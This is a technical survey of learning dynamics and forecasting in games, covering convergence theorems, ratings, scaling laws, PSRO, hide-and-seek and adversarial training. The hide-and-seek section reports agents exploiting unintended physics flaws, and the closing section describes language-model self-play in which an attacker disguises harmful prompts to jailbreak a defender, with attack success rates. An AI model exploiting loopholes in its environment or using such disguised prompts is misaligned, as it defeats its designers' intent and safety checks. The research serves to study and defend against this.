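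Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, proved that the replicator dynamic can approximate practically any smooth process with finitely many variables. For any such process, margin of error and length of time, there is a payoff table that keeps the dynamic within that margin of the process for that long. For example, they built a game with 11 strategies whose learning dynamics exactly reproduce Edward Lorenz's three weather equations, the standard illustration of the butterfly effect.

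The learners in the Lorenz game also have vanishing regret, meaning that in the long run they do no worse per round than if they had always played the single action that was best in hindsight. Low regret is a common test of whether a learning algorithm works. These learners pass it while moving along a chaotic path, so a forecaster can't infer orderly behaviour from good performance.

In *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) built a payoff table on which the replicator dynamic can run any computer program. Whether play ever reaches a given region is therefore undecidable in general, as is the winner from some positions in Magic: The Gathering. The region could be the neighbourhood of an equilibrium, so no algorithm can always tell whether the learners will get close to one. For multiplicative weights, which updates in discrete steps, they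 prove only that the rule can simulate programs with bounded resources, and leave the unbounded case open.

Both results concern specially constructed games. They rule out a general method for predicting learning, but they don't show that a traffic model or a simulated market will behave like a computer. The evidence that such complexity is common comes from experiments, and Andrade and colleagues cite some in which chaos was typical in games that are not zero-sum.

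### The impossibility theorem

Economists and computer scientists have proposed dozens of alternatives to multiplicative weights, some older than Nash's theorem, but none reliably reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that in some games no learning rule can, if convergence is defined strictly enough.

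The game is a variant of rock, paper, scissors in which the Nash equilibria form a closed loop with six sides, while the space of all policies is solid and has no holes. The theorem covers every rule that moves the players continuously and without randomness, based only on their current policies. It requires the rule to keep players in place once they reach an equilibrium and to move them steadily towards the loop from any other starting point.

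Under any rule of this kind, some starting points must end up somewhere other than the loop of equilibria, or keep cycling. A rubber sheet stretched over a round frame shows why. If every point on the frame has to stay in place, you can't pull the whole sheet onto the frame without tearing it. The same obstacle prevents the rule from moving every starting point onto the loop.

The theorem has two weak points. One is that the game is degenerate, meaning that numerical coincidences in its payoffs give some policy more best responses than it would normally have. Almost all games lack such coincidences, and their equilibria are isolated points instead of a loop. Milionis and colleagues partly answered this objection themselves by showing that, if the target is the set of approximate equilibria, the impossibility also holds for a family of games of positive measure around the original one. With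 payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, it held in their calculations for approximation errors of up to about 0.09.

The other weak point is the strong definition of convergence. A rule could pick one equilibrium and move the players straight towards it from wherever they are. This rule would reach a Nash equilibrium in every game, including the degenerate one. It could also slow down near the other equilibria so that players who start exactly at one stay there. But players who start just beside one would then take arbitrarily long to leave, so no fixed number of rounds would bring players close to their destination from every starting point. Under the theorem's definition, this is a failure to converge, but a forecaster who only wants to know where the players end up might not consider it one.

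Milionis and colleagues note that a random learning rule can reach approximate equilibria almost certainly. Most training of AI agents relies on random sampling, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (November 2026) found the same kind of obstacle in zero-sum games where each player sets several numbers between 0 and 1 (*Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*). They studied local equilibria, where no player gains by making a small adjustment. In one simple example with three numbers per player, these equilibria form a six-edged loop and one isolated point. The obstacle remains when the payoffs change slightly. It also applies to common methods with memory, such as momentum, but not to random methods or to those that settle for one chosen equilibrium.

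### The obstacle may be computational

A rule that moves straight toward an equilibrium is a poor model of learning, because the players would have to know the equilibrium before taking a step. Biggar and colleagues built their February 2026 argument around this point. They call a rule locally tractable if the players can compute each step in polynomial time. No known locally tractable rule always converges.

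According to the Impossibility Conjecture, if some locally tractable learning rule reached a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point, then P would equal PPAD, and Nash equilibria could be found in polynomial time. Known hardness results don't imply the conjecture, because a rule could compute each step quickly and still need exponentially many steps.

Biggar and colleagues proved special cases. One concerns the rule that heads straight for an equilibrium. If a step of this rule were quick to compute, one could find an equilibrium quickly by computing one step and searching the line through it, since they show that the search is fast. They also considered rules with a score that improves at every step until the players reach an equilibrium. If both the rule and the score were quick to compute, PPAD would shrink to CLS, the part of it whose problems can also be treated as a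 search for a local optimum. Complexity theorists think this very unlikely.

Biggar and colleagues also explain why the general conjecture may be hard to prove. The usual strategy would be to treat the learning rule as a black box, query it for its step at various points, and compute an equilibrium from the results. But suppose every query returns a tiny step in a direction that could have been computed without the rule. They show that some convergent rule always matches those steps, so the results provide no new information about where an equilibrium is.

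The conjecture still appears to be open as of December 2026. Soleymani and colleagues discuss the work in their November paper without mentioning a proof or a counterexample, and none seems to have been published elsewhere. Even if true, the conjecture concerns only rules that must work in every game.

### Predicting a set of outcomes

If play doesn't settle on a point, one can try to predict the region where it stays. A graph of the game has a dot for each combination of actions, and an arrow from one dot to another whenever a single player could make that switch without doing worse. A sink equilibrium is a group of dots where following the arrows can lead from any dot to any other in the group, but never out of it.

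The two robots choosing between radio channels A and B have four possible combinations. Both on A and both on B are sinks, since neither robot gains by switching alone. If they are on different channels, the robot on B can gain 2 points by switching to A, or the robot on A can gain 1 point by switching to B. If the chance of each switch is proportional to the gain, mismatched robots end up on A two times out of three. If all four combinations are also equally likely at the start, the forecast is A with probability ¼ + ½ × ⅔ ≈ 58% and B with probability 42%. This forecast gives probabilities, which a list of equilibria does not, but it requires assuming how the robots learn and where they begin.

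*Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) developed this into a general method. It takes the switching probabilities from a noisy version of the replicator dynamic as the noise goes to zero. For a game written out as a table, the method finds the sinks in nearly linear time. If play starts from definite actions, it also quickly computes the probability of ending in each sink. For other starting points, it estimates these probabilities by simulation, which worked well for fairly large games. In games with a compressed description, such as a network in which each player's payoff depends only on its neighbours, finding the sinks is PSPACE-complete, so it is probably infeasible for large networks.

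The forecast is more useful when the sink is smaller. In matching pennies, the arrows cycle through all four combinations, so the whole game is one sink and the forecast excludes nothing. Lloyd Shapley published a game in 1964 in which each player has three actions, which makes nine combinations. Fictitious play spirals away from the game's only equilibrium into a cycle of six combinations. That cycle is the sink, so the forecaster can exclude the other three combinations in the long run and predict the order of the six.

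In Shapley's game, even the players' average behavior does not converge to the equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, explain that cycles of four, like the one in matching pennies, are a special case in which the average of fictitious play does approach an equilibrium. In two-player games whose equilibrium uses every action, the average fails to converge if play follows a longer cycle. They also give a polynomial-time test for whether a cycle survives small disturbances, and prove that every cycle that forms a sink survives them. Earlier researchers had shown that the players in a three-player game of this kind can earn far more on the cycle than at the equilibrium, so a forecaster who assumed equilibrium play would get both the actions and the payoffs wrong.

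Sinks don't always match the regions that attract learners. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) disproves the conjecture that each attracting region of the replicator dynamic corresponds to exactly one sink, using games in which learners move away from some point inside the sink. The match does hold in two-player games that meet a condition the paper calls pseudoconvexity, including zero-sum games. Outside such classes, the sinks are a good first guess at where learning leads, but the forecaster has to check it.

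### Making play itself settle

In two-player zero-sum games, a designer who controls the learning rule can choose from several that don't spiral. One is optimistic multiplicative weights, which replaces the latest payoff in the update with twice the latest payoff minus the one before. This makes each player react to where the opponent is heading, and Cheung and Tao note that play under this rule converges to a Nash equilibrium.

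Regularised learning instead penalises each player for moving away from a reference policy. It subtracts τ × log(π / π₀) from the payoff of every action, where π is the action's current probability, π₀ is its probability under the reference policy, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. In matching pennies, with an even mixture as the reference, τ = 0.5, and everything else as before, each round shrinks a player's log-odds by a quarter before adding the usual change. Near the equilibrium, the distance from it falls by about 10% per round instead of growing by about 12%. After 14 rounds, the players show heads with probabilities 0.49 and 0.48, compared with 0.84 and 0.53 without the penalty.

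In that example, the reference policy was already the equilibrium. With any other reference, the penalty pulls the players to a compromise between the reference and the equilibrium. The remedy is to let play settle, make the resulting policy the new reference, and repeat. The compromises then approach an equilibrium of the original game. DeepMind used this method in 2022 for DeepNash, a program that learned the board game Stratego through self-play and reached the level of expert human players. In Stratego, each side hides the identity of its pieces, and the game is far too large to solve.

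The guarantee covers an idealised version of the method that computes every update exactly, in two-player zero-sum games. DeepNash approximates the updates with a neural network, and nobody can compute its exploitability in the full game, so the evidence that it came close to an equilibrium is its record against opponents. Settling at a stable point wouldn't be enough to prove it, because Cheung and Piliouras warn that in more complicated zero-sum problems, such as training two neural networks against each other, optimistic methods can settle at points that are not equilibria.

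## What can be forecast by measurement when the game cannot be solved?

Most games are too large to solve, and learning agents may not settle at an equilibrium anyway. A forecaster can still measure how trained agents perform and extrapolate from the results, using ratings to predict who will win a match and scaling laws to predict how strong an agent will be before anyone trains it. The forecaster can also analyze a table of results between trained policies in place of a game too large to write out in full. It is much harder to forecast what kind of strategy the agents will discover.

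### Ratings

The Elo system, best known from chess, gives each player a single number. Count a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If players i and j have ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, the expected score of player i is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 400 points above the opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10⁻¹) = 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

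The only input is a list of match results. A program searches for the ratings that make those results most likely. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) describes this procedure in detail. The fitted ratings give a forecast for every pair of agents, including pairs that have never met. If Ann leads Bob by 200 points and Bob leads Cem by 200, the forecast for Ann against Cem is 0.91. This saves many matches, since 100 agents form 4,950 pairs.

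The rating method assumes that if player A beats B and B beats C, A will usually beat C. Rock, paper, scissors violates this assumption. If one program always throws rock, another always throws paper, and a third always throws scissors, they all get the same rating, and the formula forecasts a 0.5 chance of winning in matches whose results are certain.

The forecast gets worse if the pool is unbalanced. Suppose five programs play each other once, and three always throw rock, one always throws paper, and one always throws scissors. Paper beats the three rock programs and loses to scissors, which wins no other match. The best-fitting ratings put paper 316 points above scissors, so the formula gives paper an expected score of 0.86 against scissors, even though paper always loses that match.

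Nash averaging avoids this by rating each policy on its expected payoff against an equilibrium mixture of the pool. All five programs then get the same rating, however many copies of rock there are. But equal ratings don't help predict a match. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) also notes that Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games. Multi-dimensional Elo instead gives each player extra numbers that describe the cycles, according to *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022).

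Real games combine differences in skill with cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds that cycles in chess are most common among players of medium strength. Elo forecasts should therefore be more reliable among the strongest players, although weak players have sometimes beaten superhuman programs.

### Scaling laws in board games

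A rating describes an existing agent, but a scaling law can forecast the rating of an agent that nobody has trained yet. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates performance to resources, such as the amount of computation used in training.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players race to connect their own sides of the board. Jones used AlphaZero, a form of self-play that searches ahead from the network's suggested moves at each turn and then trains the network on the stronger play that results. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Jones rated 2,800 snapshots of the networks against each other, on a scale where perfect play is zero.

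On every board, the best rating available for a given amount of computation starts at the level of random play, then rises, and flattens out at perfect play. On the rising part,

rating = 510 × log₁₀(computation) − 430 × board size − 4,400

Ten times as much computation adds 510 points. Making the board one row and one column larger subtracts 430 points, so recovering them takes 10^(430/510) ≈ 7 times as much computation.

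Jones then fitted the curve to only the small boards and used it to predict performance on the larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and their error shrank exponentially as Jones added boards to the fit. Performance rose smoothly, without the jump Jones had thought possible if a network suddenly learned a key idea.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, explained how such results relate to the power laws known from other areas of machine learning. Define a player's strength γ by r = 400 log₁₀ γ. The Elo formula then becomes E = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). If the rating rises by c points whenever a resource X grows tenfold, strength is proportional to X^α with α = c/400, and

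E = 1 / (1 + (Xⱼ / Xᵢ)^α)

They trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after every move. The exponents for the two games were almost identical:

| Game | Resource | Exponent α | Expected score with twice the resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | network size | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Pentago | network size | 0.87 | 0.65 |
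| Connect Four | computation | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Pentago | computation | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Hex (data from Jones) | computation | about 1.3 | 0.71 |

Jones had summarised the Hex result as winning two-thirds of the time with twice the computation, but that would be an exponent of 1.

A designer can also use the exponents to choose how large a network to train. The best size grows as computation to the power 0.55/0.88 ≈ 0.62, so with ten times the computation, the best network is about four times larger. In both games, the agents that performed best for a given amount of computation fit this rule.

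The Hex exponent is more than twice as large as either of the other two, and Neumann and Gros could not explain why. A forecaster therefore has to measure each new game separately. The trend also stops near perfect play. Neumann and Gros could anticipate this because programs that play Connect Four perfectly, and Pentago almost perfectly, already existed. In an unsolved game, nobody knows how far an agent is from perfect play.

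The accuracy of a forecast also depends on what is measured. Neumann and Gros also tested the networks on positions labelled by a solver, but the networks' errors there did not reliably predict how their playing strength would grow. For single agents, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that earlier researchers had trouble predicting average reward at larger scales because it doesn't change smoothly. The study instead found power laws for the best model size and training settings, and noted that there is still little research on scaling in reinforcement learning.

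### Forecasts for teams of language-model agents

Researchers have since tried to forecast how well several language-model agents work together. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Teams did between 70% worse and 81% better than a single agent, depending on the task and the structure.

Their formula, which has 20 parameters, including measures of how the agents coordinate, explained 37% of the variation in success rates among combinations left out of the fit. A version with only four parameters, based on the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%, so the coordination measures added almost nothing to the forecast. The full formula picked the best of five structures in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a rule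 based on the model's ability alone. On one web-browsing test with newer models, its average error for teams was 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1. It could not reliably predict success rates for a kind of task that was not in the data used to fit it.

*AIRA_2* (2026) reports a more accurate forecast for a narrower problem. Its agents search in parallel for good solutions to machine-learning competitions, and the score is their percentile rank. With N agents working for t hours, the formula is

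P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

The researchers fitted all three constants (α, β and γ) to teams that used Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. They then switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept β, and refitted α and γ using only runs with one or two agents. The forecast for eight agents had a typical error of 3.6 percentile points, but the error varied over time. With base-10 logarithms, the refitted formula gives 62 for eight agents after three hours, when the measured score was 71.7, and 82 after 24 hours, when the measured score was 81.5.

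These curves describe averages, and a single run can turn out quite differently. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested systems of one to seven agents and found that run-to-run consistency stayed below 50% of solved tasks. A smooth average also does not help predict a sudden break, such as the collapse of a group of language-model agents.

The agents in these studies cooperate, so no opponent is trying to make the forecast wrong. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) studied bargaining, where agents' interests partly conflict, in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*. They trained a predictor on games between 13 language models and tested it on 91 agents that student teams had built. For each agent, they gave the predictor up to 16 of its earlier games, but not its code or instructions. The predictor then forecast whether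 the agent would accept an offer, or what it would propose next.

The predictor did better than a large language model asked to predict the move directly from the same games. Part of the gain came from a small language model that read the conversation. The researchers ignored this model's answer and gave its internal activations to the predictor, which cut the error in forecasting bargaining offers by 14%.

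Forecasting a whole simulated world is harder. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on forecasting Freeciv, a strategy game in which the game's own computer players run 3 to 10 civilisations for hundreds of turns. Even the complete state of the game does not determine its future, because reruns with new random numbers turn out differently. The paper therefore estimates the best possible score for a forecaster who knows everything except the future random draws. On a scale where simple baselines score 0% and this ideal forecaster scores 100%, the best model scored 29%, and a system with expert notes and tools scored 51%.

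They also changed saved games, for example by altering a civilisation's treasury, and asked the models to predict the effect. Most models predicted its direction better than chance. But in the main setting, nine of the eleven were clearly worse at predicting its size than a forecast of no effect. The models revised their forecasts just as much after placebo edits that changed nothing important. They were therefore bad at forecasting the effects of interventions, which control requires.

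### Building a small game out of matches

A rating reduces each policy to one number and so loses the cycles. An empirical game model keeps them by recording the average result for every pair of policies. Suppose that researchers have trained three policies for a two-player raiding game, and that each match is worth 1 point to the winner and −1 to the loser. After 1,000 matches per pair, each average has a standard error of about 0.03. The row player's results are:

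| | Against Rush | Against Guard | Against Sneak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rush** | 0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Guard** | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| **Sneak** | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

Guard beats Rush, Rush beats Sneak, and Sneak beats Guard. This table is easy to solve, even though the full game may have more states than anyone could list. In equilibrium, a player uses Rush one-sixth of the time, Guard half the time and Sneak one-third of the time. Against this mixture, Rush averages −0.4 × ½ + 0.6 × ⅓ = 0, and Guard and Sneak also average 0.

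The table covers only policies that someone has trained. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a method for adding more, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Researchers freeze the mixture and train a new policy to beat it. They can use any reinforcement-learning method, because opponents that no longer learn are part of a fixed environment. They then play the new policy against the old ones, add the results to the table, solve it again and repeat.

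Suppose a new policy, Flank, averages −0.3 points per match against Rush, 0.4 against Guard and 0.3 against Sneak. Against the old mixture, it averages −0.3 × ⅙ + 0.4 × ½ + 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.25 points per match. No policy in the three-policy table could beat that mixture on average, but its exploitability in the full game is at least 0.25. In the new equilibrium, players use Rush and Flank 4/11 of the time each and Guard 3/11. They never use Sneak, which made up a third of play before, so omitting one policy can greatly change the forecast.

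In two-player zero-sum games, the table's equilibrium approaches that of the full game as long as the method keeps finding new policies, according to *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022). In practice, researchers stop when training no longer finds a policy that wins, but one may still exist that the training wasn't good enough to find. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that the theoretical guarantees don't extend to games with more players or with partly shared interests.

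Filling in the table also takes a lot of computation, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies the simulated matches as the largest part of the method's computation. With 20 policies per player, a two-player game has 400 combinations and a five-player game has 3.2 million.

### Hide-and-seek

None of these methods forecasts what a new strategy will look like. An experiment at OpenAI shows that such strategies can be hard to predict even for the people who wrote the rules. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents by self-play in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers in an arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

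Each game lasted 240 steps. The seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders earned 1 point per step if all of them were hidden and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. No agent earned anything for touching a box or a ramp, but over hundreds of millions of games the two teams went through six stages:

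1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built forts from boxes and locked them.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to climb into the forts.
4. About 10 million games later, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building.
5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers pushed a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the fort. The researchers called this "box surfing".
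6. The hiders learned to lock every box before building their fort.

Quanta Magazine reported that the designers had expected chasing, hiding and fort-building. Baker and colleagues thought the fourth stage would be the last, and box surfing surprised them. Box surfing broke none of the rules in the code. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the simulation allowed this whether or not the agent was touching the ground. A seeker could therefore stand on a box, hold on to it and drive it around.

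OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of these strategies. Packt Hub lists other exploits. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, some hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly. Others used flaws in the contact physics to remove the ramps from the arena. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

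After seeing the stages once, the researchers could expect them again under the same conditions. They plotted three independent training runs alongside the six stages and judged the sequence "fairly robust" as long as the arena varied enough from game to game. With random walls, all six stages appeared even with one agent per team and boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, full teams reached four stages and one-agent teams reached only two. Runs that used a quarter of the usual data per training update, or less, never reached the fourth stage.

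Scores would not have revealed the new strategies. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time. Baker and colleagues note that an Elo rating can show that agents are improving, but not whether they have found a new strategy or are just getting better at an old one.

Small changes to the game could also change the strategy. In one version, the hiders earned extra points for eating food that kept reappearing at random places in a central square. The hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square when its sides were one-fifth as long as the arena's, but when the sides were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

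In another version, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and the researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around it. Instead, while the seekers were still unable to move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes.

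## How is a predictable simulation used for adversarial training?

In hide-and-seek, each team improved because the other kept finding ways to beat it. Adversarial training uses this effect to make a policy hard to beat, by training it against opponents that earn reward when it fails.

### What fixed rules supply

Adversarial training takes a huge number of games, and fixed rules let a program determine who won each one. In StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players build bases and armies, a player with no buildings left has lost. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how DeepMind trained its StarCraft agent, AlphaStar, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Twelve agents trained for 44 days, and each played 16,000 matches at once.

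A designer can also reset a simulation exactly, save a copy of the opponent, and see what a different player would have achieved in the same situation.

Even when the rules are fixed, agents may never discover some strategies through trial and error. For example, a StarCraft agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse when it first tries air units, so it may never learn how to use them. Vinyals and colleagues therefore first trained their agents on 971,000 recorded human games and penalised them for straying from human play.

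### The training loop

Let R(π_D, π_A) be the average total reward of a defender with policy π_D against an attacker with policy π_A. The designer wants to solve

max over π_D of (min over π_A of R(π_D, π_A))

In a zero-sum game, a defender that solved this would have an exploitability of zero. Nobody can compute the solution directly for policies stored in large neural networks, so designers approach it in steps:

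1. Freeze the defender, so that it stops learning.
2. Train an attacker against it, using any reinforcement-learning method.
3. Save the attacker and add it to a pool.
4. Retrain the defender against the pool.
5. Repeat until new attackers do no better than the old ones.

PSRO is one version of this loop, in which the equilibrium of a results table decides how often each saved policy plays.

Suppose the defender is a robot that guards a simulated warehouse with two doors. The table gives the share of break-ins it stops:

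| | Attacker uses front door | Attacker uses back door | Attacker uses a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guard front** | 90% | 20% | 10% |
| **Guard back** | 30% | 80% | 50% |

At the start, the defender always guards the front, and the pool contains only an attacker that uses the front door. With the defender frozen, a new attacker learns to use the back door, and the defender stops only 20% of its break-ins. The defender then retrains against both attackers, because if it retrained against the new one alone, it would always guard the back, and the next attacker would return to the front. If it guards the front with probability p, it stops 0.3 + 0.6p of the break-ins at the front and 0.8 − 0.6p of those at the back. The cycle ends with the defender setting p to 5/12, which makes the two rates equal and stops 55% of break-ins at either door.

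In the next cycle, an attacker learns to make a noise at one door and enter by the other. The defender stops this decoy attack only 5/12 × 10% + 7/12 × 50% ≈ 33% of the time. After retraining, the defender guards the front one time in five and stops 42% of break-ins by either the front-door or the decoy attacker, and 68% by the back-door attacker. Its worst result against the pool has fallen from 55% to 42%, even though it has become harder to beat. A defender's worst result against its pool is only an upper limit on what it can guarantee, and the 55% was an overestimate because the pool did not yet include the decoy attacker.

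The defender's strategy also depends on how much weight it gives each attacker. If it met all three equally often and maximised the average share of break-ins it stopped, it would always guard the back. That would stop 53% of break-ins on average, but only 30% of those at the front.

### Self-play and leagues

In plain self-play, an agent trains only against the latest version of itself. The two are always about equally strong, so the agent learns quickly. But it can forget how to beat earlier opponents and cycle through the same strategies, like a warehouse robot that retrains only against the newest attacker.

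Vinyals and colleagues measured this in a smaller version of their training, with one map and one match-up. Plain self-play produced an agent with an Elo rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 of the best method they compared. They also recorded the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, which averaged 46% over training for plain self-play and 71% for the best method.

An agent that played all its past versions equally often remembered almost as well, with 69%, but its rating was only 1,143. It wasted many games on old opponents that it nearly always beat. The best method used self-play for half its games and chose old opponents by difficulty for the other half. The chance of picking an old opponent was proportional to (1 − x)ᵏ, where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and a larger k puts more weight on the hardest opponents. With k = 2, an agent that beats three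 old opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time would meet them in about 1%, 23% and 76% of these games.

For the full-scale training, DeepMind added specialised opponents and called the whole group a league. It had three main agents, one for each of the game's three "races", which have different units and buildings. Three "main exploiters" trained only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses. Six "league exploiters" looked for strategies that would beat every agent in the league. Once an exploiter won more than 70% of its games, or reached a time limit, DeepMind saved a frozen copy of it. Main exploiters then started again from the policy learned from human games, and league exploiters did so a quarter of the time. An exploiter didn't have to play well overall, as long as it exposed a weakness that the main agents could learn to fix.

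The main agents played 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against past members of the league. The remaining 15% were against past main agents they could no longer beat and past main exploiters. In the smaller version of the training, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

The league eventually contained almost 900 saved players. About three million rock-paper-scissors cycles involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 involved main agents alone, so the main agents had largely escaped these cycles. In online games, AlphaStar rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. However, its opponents didn't know who they were playing, so these games did not measure how easily someone could exploit it over repeated matches. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft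 II* later gave each exploiter a specific goal and reported that such exploiters were much better at spotting weaknesses.

### An adversary that disturbs the environment

The opponent can be a source of physical disturbance instead of another player. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk, hop or balance a pole while an adversary pushed them. They wanted policies that would still work if the robot's mass or the floor's friction differed from training. Listing every possible difference is impractical, but many act like an extra force. Higher friction, for example, acts like a push against the direction of movement at the point of contact. A robot that has learned to withstand the most damaging pushes should therefore cope with many such differences.

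The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's, and each learns in turn while the other is frozen. Some of what the adversary learned is easy to understand. When a cart was moving fast with its pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to keep it from falling. Pushing the other way would have worked less well, because the cart could have slowed down.

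Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with the adversary and 50 without. Even with no disturbance, the best policy trained with the adversary got more reward than the best one trained without it on two of the five tasks (5,854 against 5,418 for a two-legged walker) and about the same on the other three. When they changed both mass and friction in the simulator, the policies trained with the adversary got more reward for most combinations of the two.

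The designer has to choose how hard the adversary can push. With no force, the method is ordinary training, while an adversary that is too strong can always prevent the robot from succeeding. The training can also be unstable. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) notes that other researchers found instability even in simple problems with linear dynamics. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adds that the zero-sum version can make agents too cautious. It instead treats the robot as a leader that accounts for the adversary's response when it learns, and drops the strict zero-sum reward so that the adversary creates difficult but solvable problems.

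### An adversary that designs the levels

An adversary can also build the whole environment, for example by placing the walls of a maze. If its only aim is to minimise the trainee's score, it can wall in the goal, and the trainee learns nothing. To prevent this, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, added a second agent that plays the same level. Their method, PAIRED, rewards the designer for

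regret = second agent's score − trainee's score

Suppose the designer can build three mazes. In one, walls surround the goal, and both agents score 0. Another is so easy that both score 0.9. In the third, the trainee scores 0.3 and the second agent scores 0.8. A designer that minimises the trainee's score builds the maze with the walled-in goal. PAIRED's designer maximises regret, the second agent's score minus the trainee's, so it builds the third maze, where regret is 0.5 instead of 0. This method relies on exact resets because both agents must face the same maze for the second agent's score to show what was possible.

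Agents get more reward for reaching the goal quickly, so the second agent scores higher on easier levels. The designer therefore does best with the easiest level that the trainee still fails, and the levels get harder as the trainee improves. If training reaches an equilibrium in which the designer and second agent could not do better even by changing their policies together, the trainee's worst-case regret is as low as possible. Dennis and colleagues don't claim that training always reaches such an equilibrium.

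The researchers tested the trainees on human-designed mazes that were not used in training. In the Labyrinth maze, PAIRED's trainees reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for trainees whose designer minimised their score and 0% for those trained on random levels. In another test, an adversary could push the joints of a simulated hopping robot. When the researchers removed the limits on the adversary's strength, one that minimised the robot's reward drove that reward to zero for the rest of training, but PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) later brought PAIRED's performance up to that of methods that store and replay hard levels, with changes that included rewards for more random behaviour.

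### Attackers and defenders made of language models

Developers have traditionally made language models safer by collecting prompts that draw out harmful answers, retraining the model to refuse them, and waiting for people to find new ones. Adversarial training automates this process with an attacker model that writes the prompts and a defender model that answers them, and both learn from the result. No rule determines whether an answer is harmful, so another language model judges it.

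In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a single model as both attacker and defender, in a method called Self-RedTeam. The attacker receives one of 26,000 simple requests, half harmful and half harmless, and rewrites it to disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look suspicious. A judge model, WildGuard, decides whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the defender's answer is harmful, and whether the defender refused. The defender earns reward for harmless answers, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones. The attacker earns the opposite reward, so it also wins if the defender refuses a harmless request, which prevents the defender from winning by refusing everything.

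Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the judge would rate the defender's response to any prompt as safe. They assume that a plain refusal scores 0, so the defender can always get at least 0. If some prompt pushed its average score below 0, the attacker would switch to that prompt, and the policies would not be in equilibrium. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) note that this proof covers only the average score, so a defender whose answers vary randomly could still sometimes give a harmful one. They close the gap by requiring the defender to give a best possible answer to every prompt. Both proofs apply only at equilibrium, which training may not reach, and both define safety by the judge's score.

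Liu and colleagues tested whether a learning attacker helps by comparing self-play with training the defender alone on a fixed set of attacks. The table shows how often two sets of disguised harmful prompts succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. Helpfulness is how often its answers to ordinary requests beat those of a reference model.

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | WildGuardTest attacks that succeed | Helpfulness |
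|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 16.9% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 9.4% | 22.5% |
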